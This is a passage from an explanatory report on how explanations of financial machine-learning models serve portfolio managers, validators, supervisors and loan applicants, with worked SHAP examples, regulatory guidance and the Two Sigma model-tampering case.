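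The boundaries between themes are partly a matter of choice. When a share price falls, the stock becomes cheaper relative to its earnings and also loses momentum, so the same fall can be a reason to buy under "value" and to sell under "momentum". A theme's contribution also depends on when its features are grouped. If a model multiplies both momentum features and volatility together, SHAP splits the effect of that product three ways, and adding up the momentum parts afterward gives momentum two thirds of it. Treating momentum as a single feature from the start gives it half. Both answers are valid, so the developer should tell the manager which one the screen displays.

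### "Why E and not C?"

SHAP values compare a stock with the average. A manager with enough cash for one purchase has to compare it with another stock. Subtracting C's contributions from E's gives the answer to "why E and not C?":

| Theme | E minus C |
|---|---|
| Momentum | −1.2 |
| Volatility | −0.4 |
| Earnings | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.6 |

Momentum and volatility played no part in the explanation that compared E with the average stock. When E is compared with C, they are the reasons E's forecast is lower, and only the earnings surprise raises E's forecast relative to C's. Both explanations are faithful to the model but differ because they use different baselines. The useful baseline for a manager is whatever the money would otherwise go into, whether that is another candidate, a current holding or the index the fund is trying to beat.

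Comparing two stocks can also be useful when their forecasts are almost equal. Stocks A and B have forecasts of 0.1% and 0.2%. Momentum raises A's forecast by 1.5 points relative to B's, while volatility raises B's by 1.6 points relative to A's. A is a volatile stock that has been rising, and B is a calm one that has been falling. A manager who expects a rough month may strongly prefer one over the other.

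### What property valuers wanted

Property valuers already reason in this way. To price a house, they look up recent sales of similar houses, known as comparables, and adjust each price for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that explains a model's price estimates in the same form. In one example, the tool starts from a house that sold for $600,000. It deducts $76,800 because the house being priced has less living space, adds $2,800 for its better condition and $44,800 because it is closer to the city centre, and arrives at about $570,700.

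The last adjustment is $44,800 for a difference of 0.05 miles, which a valuer would probably find hard to believe. An advantage of this format is that someone who adjusts prices for a living can spot a suspicious step without knowing anything about machine learning.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. All were willing to try AI tools. One said they would not trust a prediction without an explanation, and another called comparables and adjustments ideal because they match professional practice and are quick to verify. The professionals liked few adjustments, with one attribute changing at a time, and were wary of large ones, which suggest that the comparable wasn't similar enough.

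They had reservations about the intermediate steps. Each step describes a house that doesn't exist, such as the $600,000 house with a smaller living area, and the model estimates its price. One valuer objected that such houses "lack real market prices" and that basing further adjustments on them could add uncertainty.

The explanation of E from C has the same structure. It starts at C's forecast of 1.9%, falls to 0.7% after the momentum adjustment and 0.3% after volatility, and rises to 1.3% after earnings. By the valuers' standards it is a poor explanation, because the adjustments of 1.2 and 1.0 points are large next to the forecasts, which means C isn't much like E. More fundamentally, a comparable house has a real sale price, while C has only a forecast from the same model. A manager could use stocks from past months, whose returns are known, but a single stock's return in one month is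 too noisy to be much of a guide to what to expect from a similar stock.

The interviews are evidence of what five people in a neighbouring profession prefer. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations improved these professionals' valuations, although they did measure estimates in a separate test with 330 lay participants. Arsenault and colleagues warn about this gap and want explanations to be adapted to the user but judged by rigorous criteria that don't depend on the user's opinion.

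### How certain is the forecast?

Suppose, using invented figures, that the standard error of the forecast is 0.3 for C and 1.5 for E. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from 1.3% to 2.5% for C and from −1.7% to 4.3% for E, so only C's forecast is clearly above zero. E's standard error could plausibly be larger because very few companies in the training data had an earnings surprise as large as E's, so the model had little to learn from. The SHAP values don't show this uncertainty, because they divide up E's forecast of 1.3% in the same way whether its standard error is 0.1 or 10.

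A cautious manager could compare the stocks by the bottom of each range. E's forecast would then have to reach 4.3% for E to look as good as C.

These standard errors measure uncertainty about the *expected* return, the average over many similar cases. The actual return varies far more. If a stock's monthly return typically differs from its expected value by ten percentage points, and returns follow a normal distribution, C has about a 58% chance of a positive return and E about 55%. A manager would therefore be wrong to read "high confidence" as "this stock will almost certainly go up."

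Standard errors are routine for linear regressions but harder to obtain for neural networks. Allena (2020), in *Confident Risk Premiums and Investments using Machine Learning Uncertainties*, gets them from dropout, a common technique that switches off random units of the network at each training step so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch every unit back on to make forecasts. Allena leaves dropout running and makes 100 forecasts for the same stock, each with different units switched off. The standard deviation of those forecasts is the standard error. For example, three forecasts of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2 would give a standard error of 0.3, while −0.2, 1.3 and 2.8 would give 1.5. In simulations with known expected returns, 95% ranges built this way contained the true value nearly 95% of the time.

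Allena then tested whether the standard errors would have helped an investor in US stocks from 1987 to 2016, using a network with three hidden layers and 176 inputs. Each month, a conventional strategy buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest. Allena's version keeps only the tenth of each group with the highest confidence, measured as the size of the forecast divided by its standard error (6.3 for stock C, 0.9 for stock E).

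| Portfolio | Monthly return, equal weights | Sharpe ratio | Monthly return, weighted by company size | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stocks with extreme forecasts | 2.52% | 1.50 | 1.48% | 0.90 |
| Most confident tenth of them | 3.61% | 1.75 | 2.21% | 1.09 |
| Least confident tenth of them | 2.35% | 1.18 | 1.31% | 0.55 |

Dividing by the standard error favours large forecasts as well as precise ones, so part of this gain could come from picking stocks with higher forecasts. To check, Allena built a portfolio with the same average forecast but no confidence filter. With equal weights, the filtered portfolio still earned 0.54 percentage points a month more. It also kept an advantage after Allena removed the smallest companies and retrained the network, with an equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.22, compared with 0.99 without the filter.

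The evidence on trading costs is less convincing. According to the paper, the filtered portfolio trades more than the conventional one but still outperforms it after a rough deduction for costs. Yet the figures imply a smaller deduction for the filtered portfolio (0.93 points a month) than for the conventional one (1.26 points), when the portfolio that trades more should have the larger deduction.

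A manager shouldn't assume that every model's standard errors are this informative. Allena repeated the exercise with a linear model of 15 characteristics, and the confidence filter brought no real gain. The tenth of stocks with the most confident linear forecasts had an out-of-sample R² of 0.41%, lower than the 0.93% for a group with middling confidence. A standard error measures how much a forecast might have varied because of limited data, but not the error that comes from using too simple a model. Allena gives the extreme case of a model that always forecasts zero, which has a standard error of zero even though its forecasts are usually wrong.

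Before relying on a confidence score, a manager should ask the developer to sort past forecasts by confidence and check whether the high-confidence ones were more accurate. For Allena's network, R² rose from 0.81% in the tenth of stocks with the lowest-confidence forecasts to 2.21% in the tenth with the highest. That is a large relative improvement, but even in the highest-confidence tenth, almost 98% of the variation in returns remained unexplained.

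A later paper, *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025), offers two other ways to calculate the ranges: a formula for the standard errors of neural-network return forecasts and a resampling method that needs a manageable amount of computing. It also applies the results to investors who dislike uncertainty.

### A second model that judges the first

A firm can also train a second model to predict when the forecasting model will be right. Marcos López de Prado, who writes on machine learning in finance, introduced this idea as meta-labelling. The forecasting model predicts whether a price will rise or fall. The second model learns from which past forecasts were right or wrong, then approves or blocks each new one.

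Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger (2025), in *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance*, tried it on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Their first model was Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting network, which they trained further on 20 large US stocks.

| | "Up" forecasts that were right | Rises caught | "Down" forecasts that were right | Falls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
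| First model alone | 55% | 52% | 32% | 46% |
| With the second model's approval | 70% | 7% | 83% | 4% |

The approved forecasts were right much more often, but there were very few of them. The combined system predicted a fall on only about 2% of occasions and missed 96% of the falls that happened. This could suit a manager who loses more from a bad trade than from a missed one, but it would be of little use to a manager who must hold a full portfolio every month. The 83% may also be based on only a handful of cases, and the paper reports neither their number nor the profit after costs.

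The second model is also a neural network, so the manager gets a decision without a reason. Isufaj and colleagues propose adding a layer of explicit trading rules, which could produce statements that a manager could dispute, such as "the trade was vetoed because volatility exceeded the safe threshold". So far the rules are only a sketch, illustrated with a single price pattern.

### What managers need to know about the whole model

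Before using a model, a manager needs to know what kind of bets its forecasts lead to, whether the fund already has those bets, and in what conditions they tend to go wrong. Local explanations and confidence scores do not cover these global facts.

One of the better-developed methods for investors is in fact global. Li, Turkington and Yazdani (2020), in *Beyond the Black Box*, work at State Street Associates, the research arm of a large US financial firm, and they call their method a model fingerprint. It separates a model's forecasts into the part that an ordinary linear regression could have produced and the parts that it could not:

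1. Plot the curve of the average forecast as one input varies.
2. Fit a straight line to the curve. The *linear effect* is the average distance of the line's values from their mean.
3. The *nonlinear effect* is the average distance between the curve and the line.
4. Vary two inputs together and subtract their separate curves. The average size of what remains is the *interaction effect* of the pair.

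All the results are in units of return, so a manager can compare them directly. In the five-stock model with the extra term −0.2 × m6 × v, the linear effects match those in the developer's global ranking, from 0.48 for volatility down to 0.32 for the earnings surprise. The nonlinear effects are zero. The interaction between six-month momentum and volatility is 0.29, nearly as large as the whole effect of the earnings surprise. For a manager, this means that six-month momentum raises the forecast for stocks with a volatility below 1.5 and lowers it for stocks above that level.

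Li and colleagues found an interaction of this kind in the currency market. They trained three types of machine-learning model to forecast monthly returns on pairs of the ten major currencies, using five inputs: the difference in interest rates, a measure of fair value, the past year's trend, the relative performance of the two stock markets, and turbulence in the currency market. In a traditional strategy called the carry trade, investors buy currencies with high interest rates. All three models' forecasts matched the carry trade in calm markets and reversed it in turbulent ones. A currency manager can compare that pattern with experience without understanding the models that produced it.

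The method also splits a model's performance by type of effect. Li and colleagues built portfolios from the linear effects alone, then added the pairwise interactions, then the nonlinear effects, and attributed the remaining performance to more complicated interactions. They added interactions before nonlinear effects because an interaction can turn a purchase into a sale, while a nonlinear effect mostly changes the size of the position.

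For a manager deciding whether a complicated model is worth having, the comparison with plain regression may be the most useful result. The linear effects of all three models were almost the same as those of an ordinary regression, and the extra effects helped much more in the training data than afterwards:

| Model | Return per unit of risk, 1990–2015 (training) | Return per unit of risk, 2016 to March 2019 (test) |
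|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 1.08 | 0.95 |

The test covers only 39 months, too few to rule out a lasting advantage. But a manager who already ran a linear currency strategy would have gained almost nothing by switching during that period. A talk published by CAIA, a professional association for alternative investments, applies the same method to large US stocks.

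A model can repeat a fund's existing bets in stocks too. Momentum supplies 1.2 of the 1.4 points by which C's forecast exceeds the baseline. If the fund already holds plenty of momentum stocks, the manager may want to ignore that part, which leaves 0.2 for C. E has no momentum contribution, so it stays at 0.8. The adjustment turns C's 0.6-point lead over E into a 0.6-point deficit. The manager still has to weigh E's large standard error, but C is no longer the obvious choice despite its higher forecast. A developer who judges the model without seeing the rest of the fund would have no reason to make this calculation.

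Confidence scores also have global patterns. In Allena's study, the average standard error was 1.06% a month over the whole test and 2.31% during crises such as the 1987 crash and the failure of Lehman Brothers. Confidence was highest for stocks that were small, cheap relative to their book value, or had risen over the past year. A manager who bought only stocks with high-confidence forecasts would therefore tilt the fund towards those groups, perhaps without noticing.

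The same study suggests when to use a different model, which an explanation of a single forecast would not show. Among the stocks for which the network's forecasts had the lowest confidence, a long-short portfolio based on the 15-feature linear model earned 1.2 percentage points a month more than the network's. Among those with the highest confidence, the network's portfolio earned 0.82 points a month more.

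*Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), a paper on how the European Central Bank produces statistics, distinguishes two kinds of non-technical reader. Business experts need to understand the algorithm's decisions and have time to adapt to it. High-stakes decision makers need to understand the system "on an aggregated level" rather than through individual decisions. The same distinction applies to investing. A chief investment officer who approves a model for a whole range of funds is closer to the second group than to a manager choosing between C and E.

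### Stock pickers and rule-based funds

Portfolio managers also differ in how many explanations they can read. A stock picker who holds thirty companies can read one for every purchase. Allena's data contain more than 6,000 stocks in an average month, so the conventional strategy buys about 600 and sells short another 600, and nobody will read 1,200 explanations a month. The confidence filter cuts the number to about 120, which a small team might manage.

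Even then, the manager of a rule-based fund may have good reason not to act on them one by one. Such a fund follows a fixed procedure, and its past results are evidence about that procedure. If the manager starts removing stocks whose explanations look odd, those results no longer describe what the fund does. The manager mainly decides how much money to commit to the procedure and when to stop using it. Theme totals for the whole portfolio, followed over time, would help more with those decisions than an explanation of stock E. The post-2002 collapse in the Sharpe ratio that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measured matters to this manager as much as to the developer.

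Rule-based managers still have some use for explanations of current decisions, because they must ensure the fund follows its stated policy. De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024), in *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy*, address this for a program that learns by trial and error in a simulated market and then chooses portfolio weights directly. They found only four earlier studies that explained such programs for portfolio management, all of which explained what the program had learned in training. One described its program's strategy as buying stocks with high long-term growth, low volatility and high intrinsic value that had recently become undervalued. That is a clear global description, but it can't show whether the program still behaves that way.

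De la Rica Escudero and colleagues apply SHAP, LIME and feature importance to the decisions their program makes while trading. Suppose a fund promises its investors that it will avoid volatile stocks. If the explanations show that high volatility has begun to raise a stock's weight in the portfolio, the manager can step in before the fund loses money. To do this, the manager needs local explanations of many decisions and a rule to check them against, which is close to how a developer looks for bugs.

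### Evidence from practising managers

Two searches found no controlled study that gave practising portfolio managers different explanations of return forecasts and compared their decisions, and no first-hand statements by managers about which explanations they use. The case for local reasons, themes and confidence scores therefore rests on reasoning about the decisions managers make, tests of portfolios that no human managed, and evidence from related professions such as property valuation.

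Some of the claims about investors also come from people who produce the methods. In *Investable and Interpretable Machine Learning for Equities*, Li, Simon and Turkington (2022) aim to make a model's stock selections investable and interpretable "and therefore, believable". As State Street researchers, they presumably know what their clients ask for. But a selection is not necessarily better because a manager finds it believable, and testing whether it is would require a record of what managers did with the explanations.

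The closest field evidence concerns bankers who advise retail customers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, found that the quality of an AI system's investment advice did not fall when a banker had the final say. This somewhat eases the concern that professionals will overrule good forecasts for bad reasons. The experiment compared advice from the AI alone with advice that a banker could change, so it does not show whether a list of reasons, a set of themes or a confidence score would have helped the bankers judge when and how to change it.

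## What does an auditor, risk manager or supervisor need?

An independent checker has to decide whether a firm may keep using a model. Checkers want to know whether the firm can show that the model is sound, that staff use it for its intended purpose, and that nobody changes it without approval. The reason stock E has a high forecast matters less to them, because they don't repair the model or trade on its forecasts.

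A validator tests a particular model, usually before its first use. A risk manager tracks how much money depends on each model and what the firm could lose if it fails. An internal auditor examines whether developers and validators follow the firm's rules, and a supervisor examines the firm on behalf of a public authority. A validator may spend weeks with the code, whereas an auditor may never open it and instead asks for the validation report, the approval date and proof that the developer fixed the reported faults.

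### The evidence a checker asks for

A checker can't judge a model without knowing what its developer meant it to do. For the five-stock model, the developer would document the forecast target (returns one month ahead), the four features, the data sources and the reasons for choosing a linear formula. The documentation would also set limits on use. If the training data covered only large US companies, a manager who applied the model to small Japanese ones would be exceeding those limits, even if the forecasts looked good.

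The checker then tries to reproduce the firm's numbers. Anyone with the formula and stock A's features can recompute the forecast of 0.1%. For a large network, the checker also needs the exact version of the parameters and the data as they stood on the day of the forecast. To recompute the four SHAP values behind the forecast, or check a chart of SHAP values in a slide deck, the checker also needs the baseline and the way the software treated features it had not yet filled in.

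Reproducing a forecast doesn't show that it was good. The OCC (2011), which supervises US national banks, and the Federal Reserve jointly issued guidance that gives the fullest official account of tests that might show this. The agencies have since withdrawn it, but the techniques it describes don't depend on its being in force.

Back-testing compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developer did not use to build the model. If a model gives a 95% range for each stock's return, about 50 of every 1,000 outcomes should fall outside their ranges. If 120 do, the checker looks for the cause. Stocks tend to fall together, so 120 misses in one crash are weaker evidence against the model than 120 spread over ten years. The OCC warned banks not to assume that a model carries little risk just because decisions based on it have turned out well.

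In a sensitivity analysis, the checker changes the inputs slightly and sees whether the forecast responds as expected. Changing several inputs at once can expose an interaction that the documentation leaves out. For example, in the version of the five-stock model with the extra term −0.2 × m6 × v, one more unit of six-month momentum raises the forecast for a stock that is average in every respect by 0.3 points, and one more unit of volatility lowers it by 0.4. Making both changes together lowers it by 0.3, rather than the 0.1 expected from adding the separate effects.

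Stress tests use extreme inputs, which can reveal differences between models that a test on new data from calm years would miss. Suppose a second model, built from decision trees, gives nearly the same forecasts as the original linear formula as long as volatility stays between −2 and 2, the range in the training data. For a stock that is average in everything else, both forecast −0.3% at a volatility of 2. If a crash then pushes volatility to 6, the formula forecasts −1.9%, but the trees still forecast −0.3%, because a decision tree treats all values beyond its last dividing point alike.

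Portfolio managers also supply evidence when they override a model's forecasts. The OCC asked banks to record every case in which staff ignored or reversed a model's output, and to track how those decisions turned out. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve results, the model probably needs revision.

### Five questions about a mortgage model

Explanations can answer some of the questions that auditors, risk managers and supervisors have about a model. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of England working paper, identifies these questions using a model that predicts mortgage defaults. It lists six groups with an interest in such a model: its developers, the colleagues who check quality during development, the managers responsible for it, the control staff who check it independently, conduct regulators (who oversee how customers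 are treated) and prudential regulators (who oversee the bank's soundness).

Jung and Bracke (2019), two of the four researchers, explain the five questions in a blog post. The model's training data came from 6 million UK mortgages.

| Question | How the researchers answered it |
|---|---|
| Which features mattered in this case? | Shapley values for a single mortgage |
| What drives the model's predictions in general? | An average over thousands of single cases |
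| How does it differ from a simpler model? | The same averages for both models, side by side |
| How does the model work? | A plot of each mortgage's interest rate against its effect on the predicted risk |
| How will it perform in new conditions? | Simulations on data from outside both training and testing |

In the blog post, a customer wants to know what would bring a better rate. A bank manager asks what drives the model in general and, when replacing an old model, how the new one differs. Managers and regulators ask how the model works.

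To answer them, the researchers used a method called Quantitative Input Influence, which estimates Shapley values by changing a mortgage's inputs and recording how the predicted risk responds. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a supervisor could use it on a product whose vendor keeps the code secret, as long as the vendor lets the supervisor enter data and read the results.

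The blog post reports the effects in log-odds, a scale that is easy to misread. A contribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds of default, which raises a borrower's risk from 1% to about 2%, or from 20% to about 33%. Two bars of the same length can therefore represent very different amounts of money.

The main drivers of default included the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) and the current interest rate, as earlier economic research would suggest. The age of the mortgage ranked first in both the machine-learning model and the simple one, and the two rankings were similar apart from a few features such as the interest rate. A checker who saw only the rankings could miss how differently the models use the interest rate, which is visible in the plots. Its effect follows a straight line in the simple model, but the points form an uneven cloud in the machine-learning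 model, so the same interest rate can contribute quite differently to the predictions for two borrowers.

Bracke and colleagues also found that explanations differed a lot between groups of loans. They used clustering, which sorts cases by similarity, to find groups with typical explanations, so a checker can read one explanation per group.

New conditions were the hardest to deal with. If no mortgage in the data has an interest rate of 10%, a checker can extend the simple model's straight line to that rate. The machine-learning model has no such line, so the checker can find out what it would predict only by feeding in such cases, and there are no real outcomes to compare with the predictions. The researchers concluded that notable uncertainties remained.

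The paper demonstrates a method on one country's mortgages but does not test whether the results helped anyone supervise a bank better. A checker also has to ask whether the model in daily use is still the one the firm approved, which none of the five questions covers.

### Current rules in the US and the UK

US banking agencies used to address that question directly. Under the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, banks were to make sure that only approved people could alter a model's code, and that a log recorded every change for auditors. On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is less specific on several points:

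| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to code | Approved people only, with every change logged | No specific provision |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in development or use and no stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective, but rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
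| Soundness of the design | Evidence for the theory, data and choices made | The same kinds of evidence, though interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical |

In the last row, explanation methods have an official role as a partial substitute for theory. A validator can check a linear return model against economic reasoning term by term. For a million-parameter network, examining SHAP values or measuring how much its forecasts differ from a simpler model's may be more practical.

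Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the 2026 guidance, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers a neural network that predicts defaults, but not a language model that turns the network's SHAP values into prose, because it excludes generative and agentic AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

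The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. Its five principles cover the identification and risk rating of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm a weak model can do. The PRA defines explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and treats a lack of it as one source of a model's complexity. It also expects banks to tell users about a model's merits and limitations. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) compares SS1/23 with guidelines from four other countries. It is a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors.

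Regulators differ on how well a firm must understand a model from an outside supplier. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available. The UAE's standard would rule out a lot of current practice. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

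### Why supervisors can't rely on SHAP alone

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of after-the-fact explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME. An explanation may be unfaithful to the model, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading one can look plausible.

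These weaknesses matter more to a checker than to a developer, because the firm that supplies the explanation wants the checker to approve the model. The firm may be able to choose a flattering explanation without lying. Stock A's earnings surprise has a SHAP value of −0.2 when the baseline is the average of all five stocks. If the firm uses only A, B and D for the baseline, which all have an earnings surprise of −1, the feature's contribution to A's forecast becomes zero. The baseline falls to −0.23, the other contributions change to +0.5, +0.5 and −0.67, and the total is still 0.1%. Every number is correct, but the earnings surprise seems to have no effect on the forecast. A checker who can recompute the values with a different baseline will notice the problem.

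Checkers can get around the lack of a correctness measure by testing an explanation method on artificial data, where they know which features matter. *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, 2025) did this for credit models. SHAP was the better method at picking out the relevant features, but its explanations could vary significantly with the dataset and the type of model. A validator would therefore want to test the method on data that resemble the firm's own, since good results elsewhere may not carry over.

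Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods, because a single method may not provide enough information about a complex model or serve every reader. Most existing rules don't distinguish between readers, but guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors calls for more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders.

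They would also let firms use models that fall short of the explainability standard, if the shortfall is limited and the model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, firms would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. This seems reasonable for a supervisor mainly concerned with losses. A circuit breaker can limit losses even if nobody understands the model, but it wouldn't help a validator find out why the model failed.

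Rules on model changes don't define what counts as a change to an AI model. A model that retrains every month on new data has different parameters each month. Approving each new set by hand would be slow, and ignoring them would make tampering easy. A workable compromise is to approve the retraining procedure and rerun it from time to time on the archived data. If the result differs from the parameters in use by more than the procedure's own randomness can explain, someone or something else has changed them.

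### The Two Sigma case

Unapproved changes can be costly, as they were at Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades largely on computer models. Two Sigma is not a bank, so the bank guidance did not apply to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates it.

In January 2025, the SEC issued an order against two companies in the Two Sigma group. It found that employees had recognised weaknesses in the protection of the firm's models by March 2019, but the firm did not fix them until August 2023. Numerous staff could read and edit a database that held some of the models' parameters. The SEC also found that the firm had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, which no court tested, and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. By then they had voluntarily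 repaid $165 million to affected clients.

The SEC sued the former employee, Jian Wu, in September 2025. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that he secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. It also alleges that he told Two Sigma the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. The SEC says this harmed certain clients by at least $165 million, the amount the firm repaid.

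Prosecutors announced criminal charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering on the same day. They allege in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, that Wu changed parameters after the firm had approved and released his models, and that he tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. The firm paid him about $23 million for the year as a result, according to the indictment. Prosecutors also allege that when the firm discovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. Wu was a fugitive at the time of the announcement.

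Copied forecasts can do harm even if each one is reasonable. A firm that treats two models' forecasts as independent will tend to put more money on a stock that both predict will do well. If one model merely copies the other, the firm has increased its bet without any new evidence. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

If the allegations are true, several ordinary records could have exposed the changes:

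| Record or test | What a checker would have found |
|---|---|
| Log of parameter changes | New values with no matching approval |
| Sealed copy of the approved parameters | Differences from the parameters in use |
| Forecasts recomputed from the approved version | Forecasts that did not match the live ones |
| Correlations between models' forecasts | Supposedly distinct models that moved together |
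| Tests on data chosen by the checker | Results that differed from the developer's |

The log only works if developers can't edit it, since otherwise someone who changes a parameter can change the entry too. The alleged attempt at concealment is also a reason to compare the parameters without notice, because a developer who expects an inspection can restore the approved values beforehand.

A feature-importance chart might have missed all this. The simplest reason is timing, because a chart from the approval file describes the model before anyone tampered with it. But even a new chart can look the same. Suppose a firm already runs a model that bets on prices overreacting to earnings news:

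forecast = 0.5 + 0.3 m6 + 0.3 m12 − 0.4 v − 0.2 e

The firm then approves the original five-stock model, which differs only in its coefficient of +0.2 on the earnings surprise. Over the five stocks, the two models' forecasts have a correlation of 0.69, so the new one adds some information. If its developer secretly changes the +0.2 to −0.2, the correlation becomes 1 and the new model adds nothing. The mean absolute SHAP values stay the same, so the importance chart doesn't change.

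This invented case is unusually simple. A developer's plot of earnings surprises against SHAP values would reveal the change, whether it was deliberate or a mistake. But a real developer could alter many parameters slightly, and the resulting shift in the chart might look like the effect of routine retraining. Importance charts also describe one model at a time, so they are a poor way to detect that one model has started to copy another.

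Recomputing the forecasts would catch the invented change at once, because the live forecast for stock E would be 1.6 points below the approved version's. SHAP values would then show the checker that the earnings surprise accounts for the whole difference, and the checker could ask the developer who, if anyone, approved the change.

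## What does a customer need?

A customer usually gets a letter or a few lines on a screen, while a validator or supervisor can ask a firm for its code, data and test results. A lender forecasts whether a loan applicant will default, and an applicant who is refused wants to know why, whether the data were right, and what would change the result. An investor isn't the subject of any forecast, but gains or loses money when a firm acts on forecasts about markets. The investor has to decide whether to accept the firm's advice or, if already in its fund, whether to stay.

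### A refused loan application

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a credit score, where a higher score means a lower forecast risk of default, and approves anyone with at least 600 points. The average score is 650. One applicant has 580, and two features account for the gap:

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 3 years | 7 years | −40 |
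| Share of credit limit in use | 80% | 50% | −30 |
| Total | | | −70 |

The model is linear. Each year of history adds 10 points, and each percentage point of credit use subtracts 1. The effects in the table are therefore SHAP values with the average score as the baseline. A ranked list of reasons would put the short credit history first.

That list accurately describes the model, but the applicant can't do much with it. They can't speed up their credit history, and would have to wait two years for it to add the missing 20 points. Cutting credit use from 80% to 60% would also add 20 points, bringing the score to exactly 600. If the credit limit is $5,000, the applicant would have to pay off $1,000 of a $4,000 balance.

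The SHAP values divide the 70-point gap between the applicant's score and the average among the model's inputs, while the counterfactual explanation shows only how to close the 20-point gap between the applicant's score and the cutoff. If the lender raised the cutoff to 630, the ranked list would stay the same, but the applicant would then have to cut credit use to 30%.

An applicant who saw only the counterfactual could wrongly conclude that credit use was the main problem. They also wouldn't learn that their score will rise by 10 points a year if they wait. Other counterfactuals are possible, such as waiting one year and cutting credit use to 70%, but the most useful one is usually the one the applicant can act on soonest.

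A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee approval, because the lender may retrain the model or raise the cutoff before the applicant has paid off the $1,000. A better score doesn't always mean a safer borrower, either. The applicant could also reach 60% without repaying anything if the card company raised the limit to about $6,700.

### Checking the data

Both kinds of explanation can hide a mistake in the data. Suppose the card company raised the applicant's limit to $8,000 last year, but the lender's records still show $5,000. The applicant's real credit use is 50%, which gives a score of 610, so the lender should have approved the loan.

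Applicants need to see the values that went into the model as well as the names of the features, because they are often the best people to check those values. If a value is wrong, a letter that gives the reason as "high use of available credit" would probably not make the applicant suspicious, but they would notice the error at once if the letter said "$4,000 of a $5,000 limit". But a portfolio manager who doubts a company's earnings figure has to look it up.

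A single explanation can't show whether the lender discriminates. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the model treats groups of people, which is more a question for an independent checker.

### Reasons for refusal in US law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, not just state that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. But under the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter that listed only "length of credit history" and "proportion of credit limit used" could therefore be lawful without mentioning the 80% in the lender's records or the 60% that would have been enough.

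The commentary also allows the lender to use either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the cutoff as the baseline. Suppose the people who just pass typically have three years of credit history and use 60% of their limit. Compared with them, the applicant loses no points for credit history, and credit use accounts for the whole 20-point shortfall. A lender that used this baseline would send a more helpful letter without changing the model.

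The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, published two circulars on how these rules apply to modern credit models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. Circular 2023-03 said that they must not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it doesn't accurately describe why they refused credit.

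Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew the one on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the one on sample forms among the withdrawn documents. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents.

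The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. But it removed the regulator's explicit statement that a complicated model is no excuse for failing to do so. Consumers' lawyers may still find some use for the withdrawn documents. The National Consumer Law Center has published advice on how to cite them in court, including in cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (NCLC, 2025).

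### The right to an explanation in EU law

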